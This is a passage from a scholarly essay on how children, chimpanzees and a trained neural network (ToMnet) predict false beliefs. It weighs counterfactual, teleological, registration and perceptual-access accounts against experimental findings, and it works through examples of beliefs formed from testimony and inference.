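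Rafetseder, O'Brien and colleagues (2021), in *Extended difficulties with counterfactuals persist in reasoning with false beliefs*, found the same pattern in much older children. Their first experiment tested 60 children aged seven to fourteen and 20 adults. In one story, a mother puts sweets on a high shelf that her tall son can reach but her small daughter can't. Each child takes any sweets they can reach to their own room. The boy comes for the sweets, but because he ducks as he enters and leaves, and his mother sees him only from the corner of her eye, she mistakes him for his sister. The test questions were where the mother thinks the sweets are now, and where they would be if the girl had come instead.

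The correct answer to both questions is "on the high shelf", but many children said "in the girl's room". The seven- and eight-year-olds averaged 0.40 out of 2 on the belief questions and 0.85 on the counterfactual ones, compared with 1.70 and 1.80 for adults. Every participant had correctly identified whom the mother thought she had seen, so the children who answered wrongly knew she was mistaken about who had come, but not what followed from her mistake. In another version, the sweets were at the bottom of the cupboard, where both children could reach them, and nearly everyone answered correctly. Scores on the two kinds of question correlated at 0.56, or 0.47 after controlling for age.

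The simplest tracking account can't easily explain this result. A child following the rule that people think things are where they left them would have correctly said "on the high shelf". A child who imagined being the mother should also have answered correctly, since the mother knows where she put the sweets and that her daughter can't reach them. The children who said "in the girl's room" attributed their own bad inference to the mother. This fits the principle of humanity better than the assumption that other people reason well.

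A second, simpler experiment tested 85 children aged from just under four to twelve. The correlation rose to 0.73, or 0.56 after allowing for age, but two features of the design make this result less informative. The belief question now began by reminding children that the mother had not seen the sweets fall off the shelf, which comes close to stating the supposition in the counterfactual question. The typical wrong answer was "on the shelf", where she had left them, so a child following the simple rule would have made the same error.

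Children rarely named the real location in the footprint study, especially when answering the counterfactual questions, and almost never did in the first sweets experiment. Most of them could set aside what they knew to be true, yet they still made the same mistake on both questions. Self-control therefore can't explain why their answers matched, and the difficulty common to both questions must be in working out the situation they were supposing. Self-control may still matter for three-year-olds taking the Maxi test, who mostly do name the real location.

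Byrne (2026), in *Imaginative Thought*, reviews a similar experiment about reasons for acting. Roy hears Betty say that she wants to write a letter to a friend. While he is out, her father tells her to do her homework, and Roy comes back to find her writing. Children had to say why Roy thinks she is writing, and why she would have been writing if her father had not spoken. About a third of six-year-olds got both questions right, a third got both wrong, and most of the rest got only the counterfactual question right. Hardly any got only the belief question right. By eight, most children could answer both, and autistic children showed a similar pattern somewhat later. Byrne concludes that imagining how things could have been different is the basis for understanding other people's perspectives. But the story states both of Betty's reasons, so the child only has to remember which one Roy heard.

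### Infants and toddlers

If children need counterfactual reasoning to ascribe false beliefs, infants should not be able to do so. Yet in 2005, Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon found that 15-month-olds looked longer when a person did not reach for the box where she believed her toy to be, even if the belief was false. The philosopher Pierre Jacob recounts the resulting dispute in *If teleology is the answer, what was the question?* (Cognition and Culture). Perner replied at once that infants might rely on regularities in behaviour. An infant who has learned that people search for a thing where they last saw it would be surprised when someone searches elsewhere, even without understanding why people search where they do.

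In support of this reading, *Infants Generalize Beliefs Across Individuals* (Burnside, Neumann and Poulin-Dubois, 2020) reports that 16-month-olds extended one person's belief to a newcomer who had no reason to hold it. *Seeing the World From Others' Perspective* reports less favourable evidence. What another person believed about an object's identity affected how long 14-month-olds searched a box, and a rule about where people look does not obviously explain this. Several other infant findings have failed to replicate, so it is not yet clear how much there is to explain.

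Toddlers who help a mistaken person are harder for the teleological account to explain, because they act on what they have understood. In *Eighteen-month-old infants show false belief understanding in an active helping paradigm*, Buttelmann, Carpenter and Tomasello (2009) had a man put a toy in one of two boxes. An assistant then moved it to the other box, while he watched or was away, and locked both boxes. The man tried to open the first box, which was now empty. If he had been away, toddlers tended to open the box with the toy in it for him. If he had watched the move, they tended to help him with the empty box. Buttelmann and his colleagues concluded that toddlers had used his belief to work out what he wanted, which would be the toy if he thought it was in the box he was trying to open, and something else if he knew that box was empty.

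In *Helping as an early indicator of a theory of mind*, Priewasser, Rafetseder and colleagues (2017) explain the same behaviour without assuming that toddlers track beliefs. On their account, when the assistant moves the toy behind the man's back, toddlers take it for a trick and assume that he will come back for his toy. To see that he is going to the wrong box, they need only know that the toy isn't in it. To test this explanation, they ran an experiment with 54 children aged 18 to 32 months, in which the man struggled with a third box that had never held the toy. His false belief could not explain this, so they argued that a toddler who relied on his belief should conclude that he wanted that box open. When he had been away during the move, most toddlers gave him access to the toy instead.

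In Cognition and Culture's *Can teleology explain why very young children help a mistaken agent?*, Jacob argues that the teleological explanation relies on beliefs after all. He says that to see the move as a trick, a toddler has to understand that the assistant is trying to give the man a false belief. He adds that if toddlers understood only objective reasons, they should be baffled when the man goes to the empty box, since no fact gives him a reason to go there. Perner, Rafetseder and Priewasser reply that young children love hide-and-seek without understanding that the other player must be kept ignorant, and that toddlers can recognise the man's error by comparing what he does with what would get him his toy. On Roessler and Perner's account, toddlers then help because whatever makes it good for someone to have a thing also gives others a reason to help him get it.

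Jacob's argument about the third box is stronger. A toddler who knew what the man believed, and that he wanted his toy, might be puzzled by his choice of box and still give him the toy, so the result is compatible with both explanations. But Priewasser and her colleagues need only show that toddlers *could* have helped as they did without ascribing a belief, and their explanation of how remains plausible.

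The evidence is also weak. In a note on the data from their first study, with 28 children, Priewasser and colleagues report the expected difference but say that the data "do not clearly speak against the null-hypothesis". *Mindreading in the balance* reports a similar task with 42 adults, in which 83% helped with the now-empty box when the other person had a false belief and 87% did so when he had a true one. Adults understand false beliefs, so the toddlers' pattern of helping is not a reliable sign of that understanding.

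Jacob also objects that children in the standard test predict where Maxi *will* look, whereas the distinction between the reasons he has and the reasons he thinks he has seems relevant mainly to explaining why he failed to find his chocolate. Someone could in principle predict the search first and learn to justify it later. But in the footprint and sweets experiments, children also had only to predict beliefs, and their answers still varied with how they reasoned about the alternatives. Jacob also doubts that a fact can cause an action unless the agent represents it. If he is right, pure teleology is a poor theory of why people act, but three-year-olds might still use it.

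### Do adults reason this way?

Perner and Roessler claim that adults, too, ordinarily understand each other through facts that give people reasons. There is little direct evidence for this. Adults do say things like "She's running because the train is leaving", without mentioning beliefs. But it would be very odd to add "though she doesn't believe it is leaving", so one can argue that the speaker had already tacitly ascribed that belief to her.

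The psychologist Bertram Malle and his colleagues have collected thousands of everyday explanations of behaviour. Across five studies, about 80% of people's explanations of their own actions and 60% of their explanations of other people's cited what Malle counts as the agent's beliefs or desires. Most of the rest cited background causes such as laziness or upbringing, which are not the agent's reasons for acting. However, Malle counts "because she was late" as citing a belief, and people left out the words "she thought" more often than they included them. His figures therefore don't show whether the speakers had the fact or the belief in mind.

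Perner and colleagues can reply that a fact gives someone a working reason only if she is aware of it, and that speakers usually leave this unsaid. The odd-sounding addition does not refute them, because adults can take something for granted without representing it. It is just as odd to say "The car started because she turned the key, though the battery was dead", but people can explain why a car started without thinking about its battery. This reply only defends the claim about adults against an objection, however. The experiments with children provide no positive evidence that adults *routinely* think in this way.

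### Reasons or only suppositions

The experiments are good evidence that many children work out a false belief by supposing that events went as the other person thinks they did. It is less clear that these children think the person has *reason* to hold that belief. In the sweets story, a child could suppose that the girl had come, work out where the sweets would be, and conclude that the mother thinks they are there, without considering whether her evidence supports that belief.

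In 1999, Donald Peterson and Kevin Riggs proposed a similar procedure, which they called adaptive modelling. They suggest that a child temporarily sets aside whatever she knows that the other person doesn't, looks up the answer in what remains, and ascribes it to that person. Rafetseder and colleagues object that this procedure should be equally easy whether the sweets are on the high shelf or at the bottom of the cupboard, but they accept that a more precise version might predict the difference in difficulty. If we add that younger children set aside too much, including where the sweets were that day, adaptive modelling produces the same mistakes without any reference to reasons.

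Rafetseder and Perner argue that only the teleological account explains why children should use suppositions at all. On this account, children need suppositions to see a mistaken person as rational. That would be a good motive, but children might also use suppositions because they have found that they give the right answer.

We can't use the stories to tell these possibilities apart, because in each story the supposition alone determines the answer. If the girl had come, the sweets would be on the high shelf, and this is also what the mother has reason to think. What follows from the supposition and what the person has reason to think can differ when someone draws a conclusion from a clue. For example, supposing that Sam's coat hook is empty doesn't determine whether he has gone home or out for a sandwich. To predict what Nora will conclude from the empty hook, a child would have to consider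 what it gives her reason to think, or know what people usually conclude from an empty hook.

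## Predicting without reasons: behaviour rules, registrations and learned predictors

People usually take an empty coat hook to mean that the coat's owner has left. Someone who knows this can predict what Nora will believe without considering whether the hook is good evidence. This is predictive tracking, the kind of prediction that tracking accounts describe.

Butterfill and Apperly (2013), in *How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind*, explain tracking with an analogy. Sinéad has no conception of toxins, but she treats foul-smelling food as dangerous and doesn't offer it to her friends. She represents only odours, but this lets her track toxicity within limits. Butterfill and Apperly ask whether belief also "has something like an odour", which a predictor could represent instead of the belief.

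The idea can be made more exact. Let $B(s)$ be what a person believes in situation $s$, and let $C(s)$ be the cue, meaning the facts about the situation that a predictor records. The predictor applies some rule $f$ to the cue, and tracks the belief over a range of situations $R$ if

$$f(C(s)) = B(s) \quad \text{for all or nearly all } s \in R$$

Someone who works from reasons can meet this condition too. A predictor is *only* tracking if neither the cue nor the rule represents anything as supporting the belief. The condition also implies that a tracker's mistakes depend on which facts its cue leaves out, because no rule can predict both beliefs correctly when two situations produce the same cue but different beliefs.

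### Behavioural abstractions

A tracker might represent only behaviour. Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee minds*, suggest that chimpanzees predict each other in this way. A chimpanzee that sees another with pursed lips and bristling hair can classify this as a threat display and expect a charge. Andrews (2005), in *Chimpanzee Theory of Mind*, quotes their fuller 2004 description of such a system. The system has a store of specific behaviours and of regularities abstracted from them, a network of statistical links between these, and an ability to compute from the links what others will probably do. Povinelli and Vonk accept that chimpanzees have abstract concepts and don't claim that they merely react to stimuli, but think these concepts may all be concepts of behaviour.

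To predict what Maxi will do, such a system needs a category like "was there and facing the thing when someone put it away", and it must link this category to going back to the same place. Maxi was facing the red cupboard when the chocolate went in and was absent when it came out, so the system predicts that he will go to the red cupboard.

Brian Hare, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello put chimpanzees in a similar position to the children who hear about Maxi. A subordinate and a dominant chimpanzee both watched an experimenter hide food. The experimenter then moved it, and the dominant either saw this or didn't. Subordinates were more likely to go for the food if the dominant had missed the move, apparently because they understood that he didn't know where it was. But Povinelli and Vonk point out that a subordinate could have learned that animals seldom go after food if they were absent when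 it was put in its present place. To work out what the dominant knows, a subordinate first has to notice whether he was present and facing the food. It could predict his behaviour from that observation alone, and working out what he knows would then add nothing to the prediction.

Povinelli and Vonk conclude that no prediction test based on a familiar behavioural cue can show that an animal thinks about mental states, however many controls the experimenters add. They propose a test with an unfamiliar cue instead. A chimpanzee puts her head in a red bucket, which leaves her in darkness, and in a blue one that she can see through. She then meets people wearing these buckets for the first time. If she begs only from the person in the blue bucket, she has probably used her own experience to work out who can see her. Andrews argues that this test is open to the same objection as the old ones.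 Twenty years after first raising the problem, Povinelli was much less hopeful that experiments could solve it.

One difficulty for a purely behavioural system is the number of links it needs. Suppose there are ten ways in which someone could come to think that the chocolate is in the red cupboard, and ten things he might do as a result. Connecting each way directly to each action takes 100 links. If the predictor represents one state that all ten ways lead to and all ten actions follow from, it needs only 20. Povinelli and Vonk accept that such a state could explain some imaginable data more simply, but they think the actual data on chimpanzees don't require it. People's predictions of each other are more varied, so the argument is stronger for them, but it only supports a state that connects what happens to a person with what he does. It doesn't show that the predictor must think of the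 person as having reasons for being in that state.

A behavioural system leaves out why one thing follows another. If Maxi's mother tells him from the window that she has moved the chocolate, the system can predict the change in his search only if it has a link between such announcements and where people search. It can't work out that her announcement gives Maxi better information than his memory does, and that this is why it matters.

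### Registration

Butterfill and Apperly's proposal includes a state called registration, which relates an agent, an object and a place, and connects the agent's past encounters with the object to his later actions. An agent registers an object at the place where he last encountered it, and when he tries to get the object, he will act as though it were there. Maxi last encountered his chocolate at the red cupboard, so he will look there. If he had watched his mother move it to the green cupboard, he would have registered it there instead.

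A registration can be wrong, because the object may have moved. A child or an animal that keeps track of registrations can therefore pass many false belief tasks. *Commentary on Butterfill and Apperly* (2013) describes such abilities as more sophisticated than generalising about behaviour but less sophisticated than ascribing beliefs. It credits Butterfill and Apperly with stating their version precisely enough to test.

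The tests depend on the fact that beliefs, unlike registrations, are about an object under a particular description. Low, Apperly and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive Architecture of Belief Reasoning in Children and Adults*, give the example of Lucy, who can believe that the morning star is above the horizon without believing that the evening star is, although they are the same object. A registration connects her to the object however she thinks of it, so someone who tracks only registrations can't represent her mistake.

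Suppose that Maxi's chocolate is shaped and painted like a toy mouse, but he has only seen it wrapped in foil. He leaves it in the red cupboard and goes out, and his mother unwraps it. He comes back and watches her put what looks like a toy mouse into the green cupboard. When he wants his chocolate, he will look in the red cupboard. A predictor that uses registrations will wrongly predict the green cupboard, because the mouse is the chocolate and that is where he last encountered it.

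Low and colleagues describe a similar experiment with a robot that is red on one side and blue on the other. Someone who likes blue things sees the blue side as the robot moves from box A to box B, and the red side as it moves back. She has reason to think that there are two robots and that the blue one is still in B. The participants, who were three-year-olds, four-year-olds and adults, knew that there was only one. When they anticipated her search, they looked at box A, where the robot was. Yet four-year-olds and most adults correctly said that she would search box B. The same participants looked in the right place on an ordinary false belief task about location. In a second study, adults still looked at box A, even though they learned earlier that the robot had two colours and so had more time to take this into account.

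These results fit Low and colleagues' view that people have two systems for predicting each other. The fast one, which infants share, uses states like registrations, and the slower one, which develops later, uses beliefs. Critics hold that infants already represent beliefs, and that three-year-olds fail the Maxi test only because answering questions makes extra demands on them. They cite a study in which 17-month-olds watched a thief replace a rattling toy with a silent one. The infants looked longer if the toys did not look alike, as though they expected the thief to want the owner to mistake the silent one for the original.

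Low and colleagues reply that this would be a very inept theft, because the thief could have taken a toy from a closed box that held at least three rattling ones. That isn't decisive, since someone can understand a bad plan. Their stronger objection is that the conditions also differed in how often toys that looked like the final one had rattled, so the infants may have been responding to that difference.

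Registration leaves out how Maxi thinks of the object, what he has heard about it and what he has worked out. After his mother calls from the window, he still hasn't encountered the chocolate at the green cupboard, so a predictor that uses only registration still predicts that he will go to the red one. Counting hearing about an object as an encounter with it would not fully solve this, because Maxi won't go to the green cupboard if he thinks his mother is joking. A predictor that takes this into account has started to consider whether he has reason to trust her.

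### Seeing, knowing and getting it wrong

A child can also predict where Maxi will search without keeping any record of where he last saw his chocolate. William Fabricius and his colleagues think many four- and five-year-olds do this, using what they call perceptual access reasoning. Hedger and Fabricius state it as two rules: people who see something know about it and people who don't see it don't, and people who know get things right and people who don't know get them wrong. Maxi can't see the chocolate when he returns, so a child using these rules predicts that he will look in the red cupboard, the only wrong one.

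Two changes to the story distinguish this from understanding Maxi's belief. In one, there is a third cupboard that has never held the chocolate. In the other, his mother takes the chocolate out while he is away, thinks about moving it and puts it back in the red cupboard. The following answers should result from three ways of reasoning:

| The child reasons from | Two cupboards | Three cupboards | Chocolate put back |
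|---|---|---|---|
| Where the chocolate is | Green (wrong) | Green (wrong) | Red (right) |
| Perceptual access | Red (right) | Red or the third, by guessing | Green (wrong) |
| What Maxi believes | Red (right) | Red (right) | Red (right) |

Fabricius and a colleague added a third, irrelevant option to several kinds of false belief task and gave them to over 150 five- and six-year-olds. Many who passed the ordinary versions chose the irrelevant option when it was available. If they had thought that Maxi, the character in one task, believed his chocolate was in the red cupboard, they would have had no reason to predict that he would look anywhere else.

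Fabricius and his colleagues gave 108 children true belief tasks, including the story in which the mother puts the chocolate back. In another task, a child found a pencil in an M&M's bag, watched the experimenter replace it with M&M's, and then had to say what Elmo, who had seen only the outside of the bag, would think was in it. As the researchers had predicted, performance on true belief tasks got worse after the age of three and later recovered. In one of their studies, 25% of children aged five and a half passed the false belief task but failed the true belief one, the pattern that perceptual access reasoning should produce. Across the studies, the share of children they classed as reasoning from beliefs rose from 10% at three and a half to 29% at four and a half, 44% at five and a half and 64% at six and a half. Hedger and Fabricius conclude that only about 35% of children understand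 belief when they turn five, although 75% pass the standard tests by then.

Oktay-Gür and Rakoczy (2017), in *Children's difficulty with true belief tasks*, explain the failures differently. They think four-year-olds understand beliefs but are confused by the question, which is odd because people seldom ask what someone thinks unless that person might be wrong. If a character has seen everything that matters, and an adult who plainly knows the answer asks where she will look, a child may suspect a trick question. Three-year-olds don't notice the oddity, because they answer from where the object is. Older children have learned that adults sometimes ask pointless questions to test them.

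To test this, Oktay-Gür and Rakoczy used a story in which the character leaves, comes back and then watches someone move the object. She has seen the move, so perceptual access reasoning gives the right answer. They gave this story, or one about an object with two identities, to 153 children aged three to ten. The youngest and oldest did better than chance, but four-, five- and six-year-olds did worse. Children who did well on false belief questions tended to do badly on these true belief questions, with a correlation of −0.42.

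In their last study, with 101 children aged three, four and six, they added a second character. For example, a horse saw the object move between boxes and an ape didn't, and children had to say where each animal thought it was. Because one animal was mistaken, it now made sense to ask about the other. On the ordinary location task, four-year-olds averaged 1.41 out of 2 for the animal with the true belief, and six-year-olds 1.67. Children of these ages who got one question right now also tended to get the other right. Both animals had been out of the room just before the questions, so on Hedger and Fabricius's account children should have expected both to be wrong.

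This is good evidence that an odd question causes much of the failure on true belief tasks, but weaker evidence that four-year-olds understand beliefs. The study changed the wording as well as the number of characters. Earlier studies asked where the character would *look*, while this one asked what each animal *thought*. The experimenters also asked beforehand which animal had been present for the move, and corrected children who got this wrong. A child could then reason that the animal that saw the move will be right and the other wrong. With only two boxes, this gives both correct answers even if the child has no idea what the mistaken animal believes.

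Oktay-Gür and Rakoczy's explanation also doesn't cover the children who chose the irrelevant third option, because those questions were about someone who really was mistaken. Perner and a colleague used a simpler three-option test and concluded that their results refuted perceptual access reasoning, but Fabricius and another colleague failed to replicate those results. In Rafetseder and Perner's footprint stories, which had four possible answers, a child who only ruled out the real state of the floor and guessed among the rest would have averaged 0.67 out of 2 on the belief questions. Children scored higher in both versions, so many of them must have been doing more than guessing this way. Perceptual access reasoning may be a strategy that some children use for a while, but it probably doesn't explain most successes on false belief tasks.

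These rules use less information than registration does. A child following them records whether Maxi can see the chocolate now, but not what he saw earlier, so she can predict that he will be wrong but cannot say what he wrongly believes. The rules also leave out knowledge gained by inference, which young children often overlook.

### A network trained on behaviour

The trackers described so far use rules that a researcher wrote. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) instead trained a neural network, a program with many adjustable numbers that training changes to improve its output. Their network, ToMnet, learned its own rules for predicting the behaviour of simple artificial agents moving around a grid of squares.

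The agents were also networks, and each had learned by trial and error to go to a star first and then collect its favourite of four coloured objects. In the main version, an agent could see only two squares in each direction but could remember what it had passed. Occasionally, when an agent stepped on the star, the four objects swapped places. If the swap happened out of the agent's sight, its next move was the same as it would have been without the swap. This put the agent in Maxi's position, with its trip to the star corresponding to his trip outside and the swap to his mother's tidying.

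ToMnet received the whole grid as input, including swaps that the agent couldn't see. One part summarised the agent's behaviour in four earlier episodes, and another summarised the agent's behaviour so far in the current episode. A third part used these summaries to predict the agent's next move, the object it would collect and the squares it would visit. Rabinowitz and colleagues trained ToMnet on 40 agents and tested it on 40 others.

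For their version of the false belief task, they made an agent pass its favourite object and walk on to the star, so that the way back to the object was to the left. They then measured how much a swap reduced the probability $\pi$ that the agent would turn back:

$$\Delta\pi_L = \frac{\pi(\text{left} \mid \text{no swap}) - \pi(\text{left} \mid \text{swap})}{\pi(\text{left} \mid \text{no swap})} \times 100\%$$

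For example, if the probability fell from 0.8 to 0.2, the reduction would be 75%. When the object's old place was within two squares of the agents, they could see that it had gone and became much less likely to turn back. When it was further away, the swap didn't affect their behaviour. ToMnet predicted the same pattern, but less sharply, with distant swaps having some influence on agents that couldn't see them.

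Rabinowitz and colleagues were most surprised that this also worked when they removed all the swaps from ToMnet's training, which left no examples of an agent misled by one. ToMnet may have relied on a more general regularity, such as that an agent's next move depends mostly on what is near it and what it has already passed. Rabinowitz and colleagues concluded that an observer can learn to anticipate mistaken behaviour just by watching competent agents that see only part of their world. They didn't credit any special feature of the network's design.

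ToMnet predicted only behaviour at first, so Rabinowitz and colleagues trained another version to predict beliefs as well. The agents learned to report where they took each object to be, and ToMnet learned to predict these reports from the agents' movements. It correctly predicted that agents that could see less would make more false reports. But this training required a record of what each agent "believed" at every step, and Rabinowitz and colleagues acknowledged that nobody has such a record of other people's beliefs.

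The information ToMnet discards is harder to identify, because its input contained everything on the grid and training determined what it used. Training did not reward keeping a distinction that made no difference to what it had to predict. For example, one agent might turn left because it remembers the blue object, and another because it always turns left after a star. If they move alike in every episode, the network can predict both without telling them apart, although only the first can be mistaken about where the object is. The agents on the grid also never communicate, so ToMnet was not trained on mistakes that arise in other ways, such as from being told something false.

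Researchers later gave networks harder tests. *Memory-Augmented Theory of Mind Network* (2023) describes a network with an added memory. To pass the paper's false belief test, an observer has to look up what each area was like when the agent last visited it and combine this with the agent's past behaviour. *Spontaneous High-Order Generalization in Neural Theory-of-Mind Networks* (2025) converts false belief stories into graphs, so researchers can vary one feature of a story at a time. This makes it easier to tell whether a network has learned a rule that extends beyond its training examples.

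ToMnet shows that a predictor can learn to anticipate one kind of false belief without anyone building a model of reasons into it. This counts against the practical reading of "requires" for a very simple world. Training could still have produced a model of the agents' evidence, and the network's success on the test doesn't show whether it did.

### The case for tracking

The strongest argument for tracking is that people need it anyway and may seldom need more. Even someone who reasons about Maxi's evidence has to start by noticing where he was and which way he was facing. In familiar situations, these observations are usually enough to predict what he will do. Povinelli and Vonk suggest that people may rely mostly on representations of behaviour in their dealings with each other, and that chimpanzees may too.

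Andrews adds that people have other ways to predict behaviour without considering anyone's beliefs. A guest who hears that her hosts are very pious can expect them to pray before dinner, even if she has never eaten with a religious family. People also expect others to do what they themselves would do, or what the situation calls for. Andrews concludes that people ascribe beliefs mainly to explain behaviour, so researchers should test for explanations. But she also reports that predictions from character traits are not very reliable, and that people overestimate how similar others are to themselves. Her examples are therefore better evidence that people often predict behaviour without considering reasons than that these predictions are accurate. Neither she nor Povinelli and Vonk measured how often people predict in each way.

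There is better evidence that tracking takes little effort, since some of it seems to happen whether people want it or not. In one experiment, adults took longer to locate a ball when an onlooker irrelevant to their task had a false belief about where it was. In another, which Low and colleagues describe, adults were slower to count the dots they could see on a wall if a figure in the picture could see fewer of them. This interference disappeared when the two views differed only in how something looked, as when one person sees a 6 and another sees a 9. Butterfill and Apperly also report that adults answer an unexpected question about someone's belief more slowly than a matched question about reality, and that merely keeping another person's belief in mind takes effort. They infer that the automatic process probably represents something simpler than beliefs. Critics reply that adults may infer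 beliefs automatically as well, and answer slowly only because they have to retrieve them from memory.

If tracking is cheap, it can be the better strategy even when reasoning about evidence is more accurate. Suppose that 95% of the situations someone meets are familiar and that tracking gives the right prediction in 98% of these, but in only 40% of the unfamiliar ones. Its overall accuracy is

$$0.95 \times 0.98 + 0.05 \times 0.40 \approx 0.95$$

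If modelling the other person's reasons raised accuracy in unfamiliar situations to 80%, overall accuracy would be about 97%. That gain of two percentage points might not justify the effort of constantly reasoning about everyone's evidence. It would matter much more if mistakes in unfamiliar situations had serious consequences, for example because someone was trying to deceive the person whose belief is being predicted.

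## False beliefs from testimony, inference and planted evidence

Maxi's false belief is easy to predict by tracking because it used to be true. The chocolate was once in the red cupboard. A predictor that has recorded where the chocolate has been can find what Maxi believes by looking up where it was when he last saw it.

This last-seen rule can only predict beliefs that were once true. It fails when someone thinks an object is in a place where it has never been, no matter how carefully the predictor has tracked who saw what. Buttelmann (2014) points out that the rule mainly explains how infants could pass tasks in which an object changes place, which is a reason to test them on other tasks too.

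People often believe things that have never been true. Someone may have told them so, they may have drawn the wrong conclusion, or someone may have planted evidence to mislead them. Anyone predicting such a belief has to work it out from something other than the object's history.

### Five mistakes about a sledge

Ines leaves her sledge by the back door and goes to school. While she is away, her father puts it in the cellar. She comes home through the front door, wanting the sledge. In each of the following stories, she thinks it is somewhere it has never been.

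Suppose Ines's grandmother saw Ines's father carry something red into the garage and thought it was the sledge. She tells Ines that the sledge is there, and Ines believes her. A predictor can get this right with a testimony rule: people believe what others tell them and otherwise go by what they last saw. But if Ines notices that her grandmother left her glasses on the kitchen table, she may doubt what her grandmother saw and try the back door first.

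Her brother Tom, who wants the sledge for himself, might instead tell her that it is in the garage. If Ines trusts him, she ends up with the same belief, and a predictor doesn't need to know that he is lying. If he has tricked her before, she probably won't believe him. The rule that people believe what others tell them therefore needs an exception that depends on what Ines knows about Tom. If the exception were "unless the speaker is lying", the rule would imply that nobody believes a lie. Even with the right exception, a predictor can only rule out the garage. Ines may think that the sledge is still by the back door, or that Tom has hidden it in his room.

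Ines may also reach a false belief by reasoning. She knows that her father moves everything from the yard into the shed whenever snow is forecast. She has just read a snow forecast without noticing that the newspaper is a week old, so she concludes that the sledge is in the shed. Her reasoning is valid, and she is wrong only because one premise is false. The testimony rule can predict that she believes the newspaper, but not where she thinks the sledge is, because the newspaper didn't mention it. If she had never learned of her father's habit, she would have read the same forecast and gone to the back door for the sledge.

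In another story, Ines reasons poorly from true premises. From her bedroom window, she can see the shed but not the back door, and she notices that the shed's padlock is open. Her father leaves it open after putting something away, so she concludes that he has put her sledge there. However, he also leaves it open after fetching tools. If Ines remembers that he was mending the roof that morning, she may not draw this conclusion.

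Finally, Tom could plant evidence without telling Ines anything. Suppose he drags another sledge through the snow to the shed and carries it away again. Ines sees the track from her window and concludes that her sledge is in the shed. But if she can also see that the snow piled against the shed door is undisturbed, she will realise that no sledge went in. She may then suspect Tom made the track to mislead her, and search his room.

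Before any of these complicating details come in, the two rules give the following predictions:

| Origin of the belief | Last-seen rule | Testimony rule | What Ines thinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her grandmother's honest mistake | Back door | Garage | Garage |
| Tom's lie | Back door | Garage | Garage |
| Valid inference from a false premise | Back door | Back door | Shed |
| Poor inference from true premises | Back door | Back door | Shed |
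| Planted track | Back door | Back door | Shed |

### Do children credit others with inferences?

To predict that Ines will look in the shed, a child has to accept that people can form beliefs about things they have neither seen nor heard about. In 1987, Beate Sodian and Heinz Wimmer published experiments suggesting that young children don't accept this. *Problems with the Seeing = Knowing Rule* (Friedman, Griffin and colleagues, 2003) describes one of Sodian and Wimmer's tasks. Children saw a transparent container of balls that were all the same colour. An observer heard that one ball would go into a bag, but left before this happened. When the observer came back, children under six said the observer didn't know the colour of the ball in the bag, yet they could work it out themselves when put in the observer's position.

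A popular explanation is that young children follow the rule that people know only what they have seen or been told. On this explanation, children keep track of what an observer has seen or been told, but not of what the observer could infer from it.

Ted Ruffman's 1996 experiments, which Friedman and colleagues cite as evidence for this rule, tested beliefs as well as knowledge. Children watched a sweet go into a box, while a doll only received a message about which sweet it was. The children tended to say that the doll would be wrong about the sweet's colour whenever she hadn't looked in the box. They found it easier to attribute a false belief to her than a true one.

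This makes it hard to interpret correct answers about mistaken inferences. Suppose a message would lead the doll to infer that a green sweet is red. A child who thinks that anyone who hasn't looked must be wrong will predict "red" without following the doll's reasoning, at least if there are only two colours to choose from. To show that she has followed it, she must also say that the doll will be right when the message points to the true colour. Ruffman's results are also hard to reconcile with the view that children work out what they would think in the other's place, because the children judged their own beliefs quite differently from the doll's.

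Friedman and colleagues object that the rule can't explain another of Sodian's findings, from 1988. Children saw someone put a chocolate in one of three drawers, two of which were red. An observer who hadn't seen this heard that the chocolate was in the red drawer. Until about age six, children said that the observer knew where it was, although they recognised that they didn't know themselves when they had only the same message. In both of Sodian's tasks, the observer hadn't seen the object being hidden and had received an incomplete or indirect message. Children should therefore have credited both observers with knowledge if they assumed that hearing a message leads to knowing, or neither if they assumed that not seeing leads to not knowing.

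A slightly different rule fits both results, so this objection isn't decisive. Children may think that someone knows the answer to a question if she has heard a sentence that sounds like an answer to it. "The red drawer" sounds like an answer to "Where is the chocolate?", while a remark about moving one of the balls doesn't sound like an answer to "What colour is it?". But Friedman and colleagues' own explanation is at least as plausible. They think children find it hard to judge how informative a message is, and so overlook both what it implies and what it leaves open. If this is right, children under six often know what someone has heard but misjudge what it gives her reason to believe.

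Friedman and colleagues also tested whether children think that seeing leads to knowing. Their first study involved 72 children aged three to five. In one task, a puppet watched a toy car go under one box and then under another. The puppet briefly left the room, but the car stayed where it was. In two other tasks, the puppet hadn't seen where the car ended up. Of the 29 children who passed a false belief question and remembered where the toys really were, only six were right about the puppet's knowledge in all three tasks. Fifteen said in every task that the puppet didn't know.

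In a second study, also with 72 children, the experimenters asked where the puppet would look. In one group, nine of the 11 children who passed the false belief task wrongly predicted that a puppet that had watched the move would look in the old place. In another group, which was asked while the puppet was still outside, only eight of the 15 children who passed made this mistake. Friedman and colleagues suggest that children have two conflicting rules and apply whichever matches the more noticeable part of the story. One rule is that people who see something know about it, and the other is that people who miss something are ignorant, even if what they missed was irrelevant.

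These results are evidence against a rule based on who saw the car move, but not against every simple rule. Perceptual access reasoning, which depends on what the puppet can see now, predicts most of the errors, because the car is hidden under a box when the puppet returns. It doesn't explain why children did better when the puppet was still outside, since the puppet couldn't see the car from there either. Some of the children may also have been misled because it is odd to be asked about someone who plainly knows the answer.

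Other studies suggest that children's difficulties go beyond neglecting inference. Vrouxaki, Freeman and colleagues (1999), in *Inference neglect and ignorance denial*, tested pairs of four- and five-year-olds and found that they also claim to know things they have neither seen nor inferred. In three experiments, Pillow, Hill and Boyce (2000), in *Understanding Inference as a Source of Knowledge*, showed children a puppet that looked at a toy, inferred its colour or guessed it. Most four- to six-year-olds didn't rate the puppet as more certain after looking or inferring than after guessing, whereas most eight- and nine-year-olds did. If younger children don't even distinguish looking from guessing, their problem can't be only with inference.

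Young children may not yet clearly understand what makes a claim well supported. In *Developmental origins of scientific thinking*, Kuhn and Pearsall (2000) showed children pictures of a race in which one runner had fancy shoes. In the last picture, one of the runners was grinning and holding a trophy. The shoes are a reason to expect their owner to win, but the trophy is evidence of who did win. Kuhn and Pearsall asked the children who had won and how they knew, and concluded that children between four and six make a category mistake about the source of knowledge.

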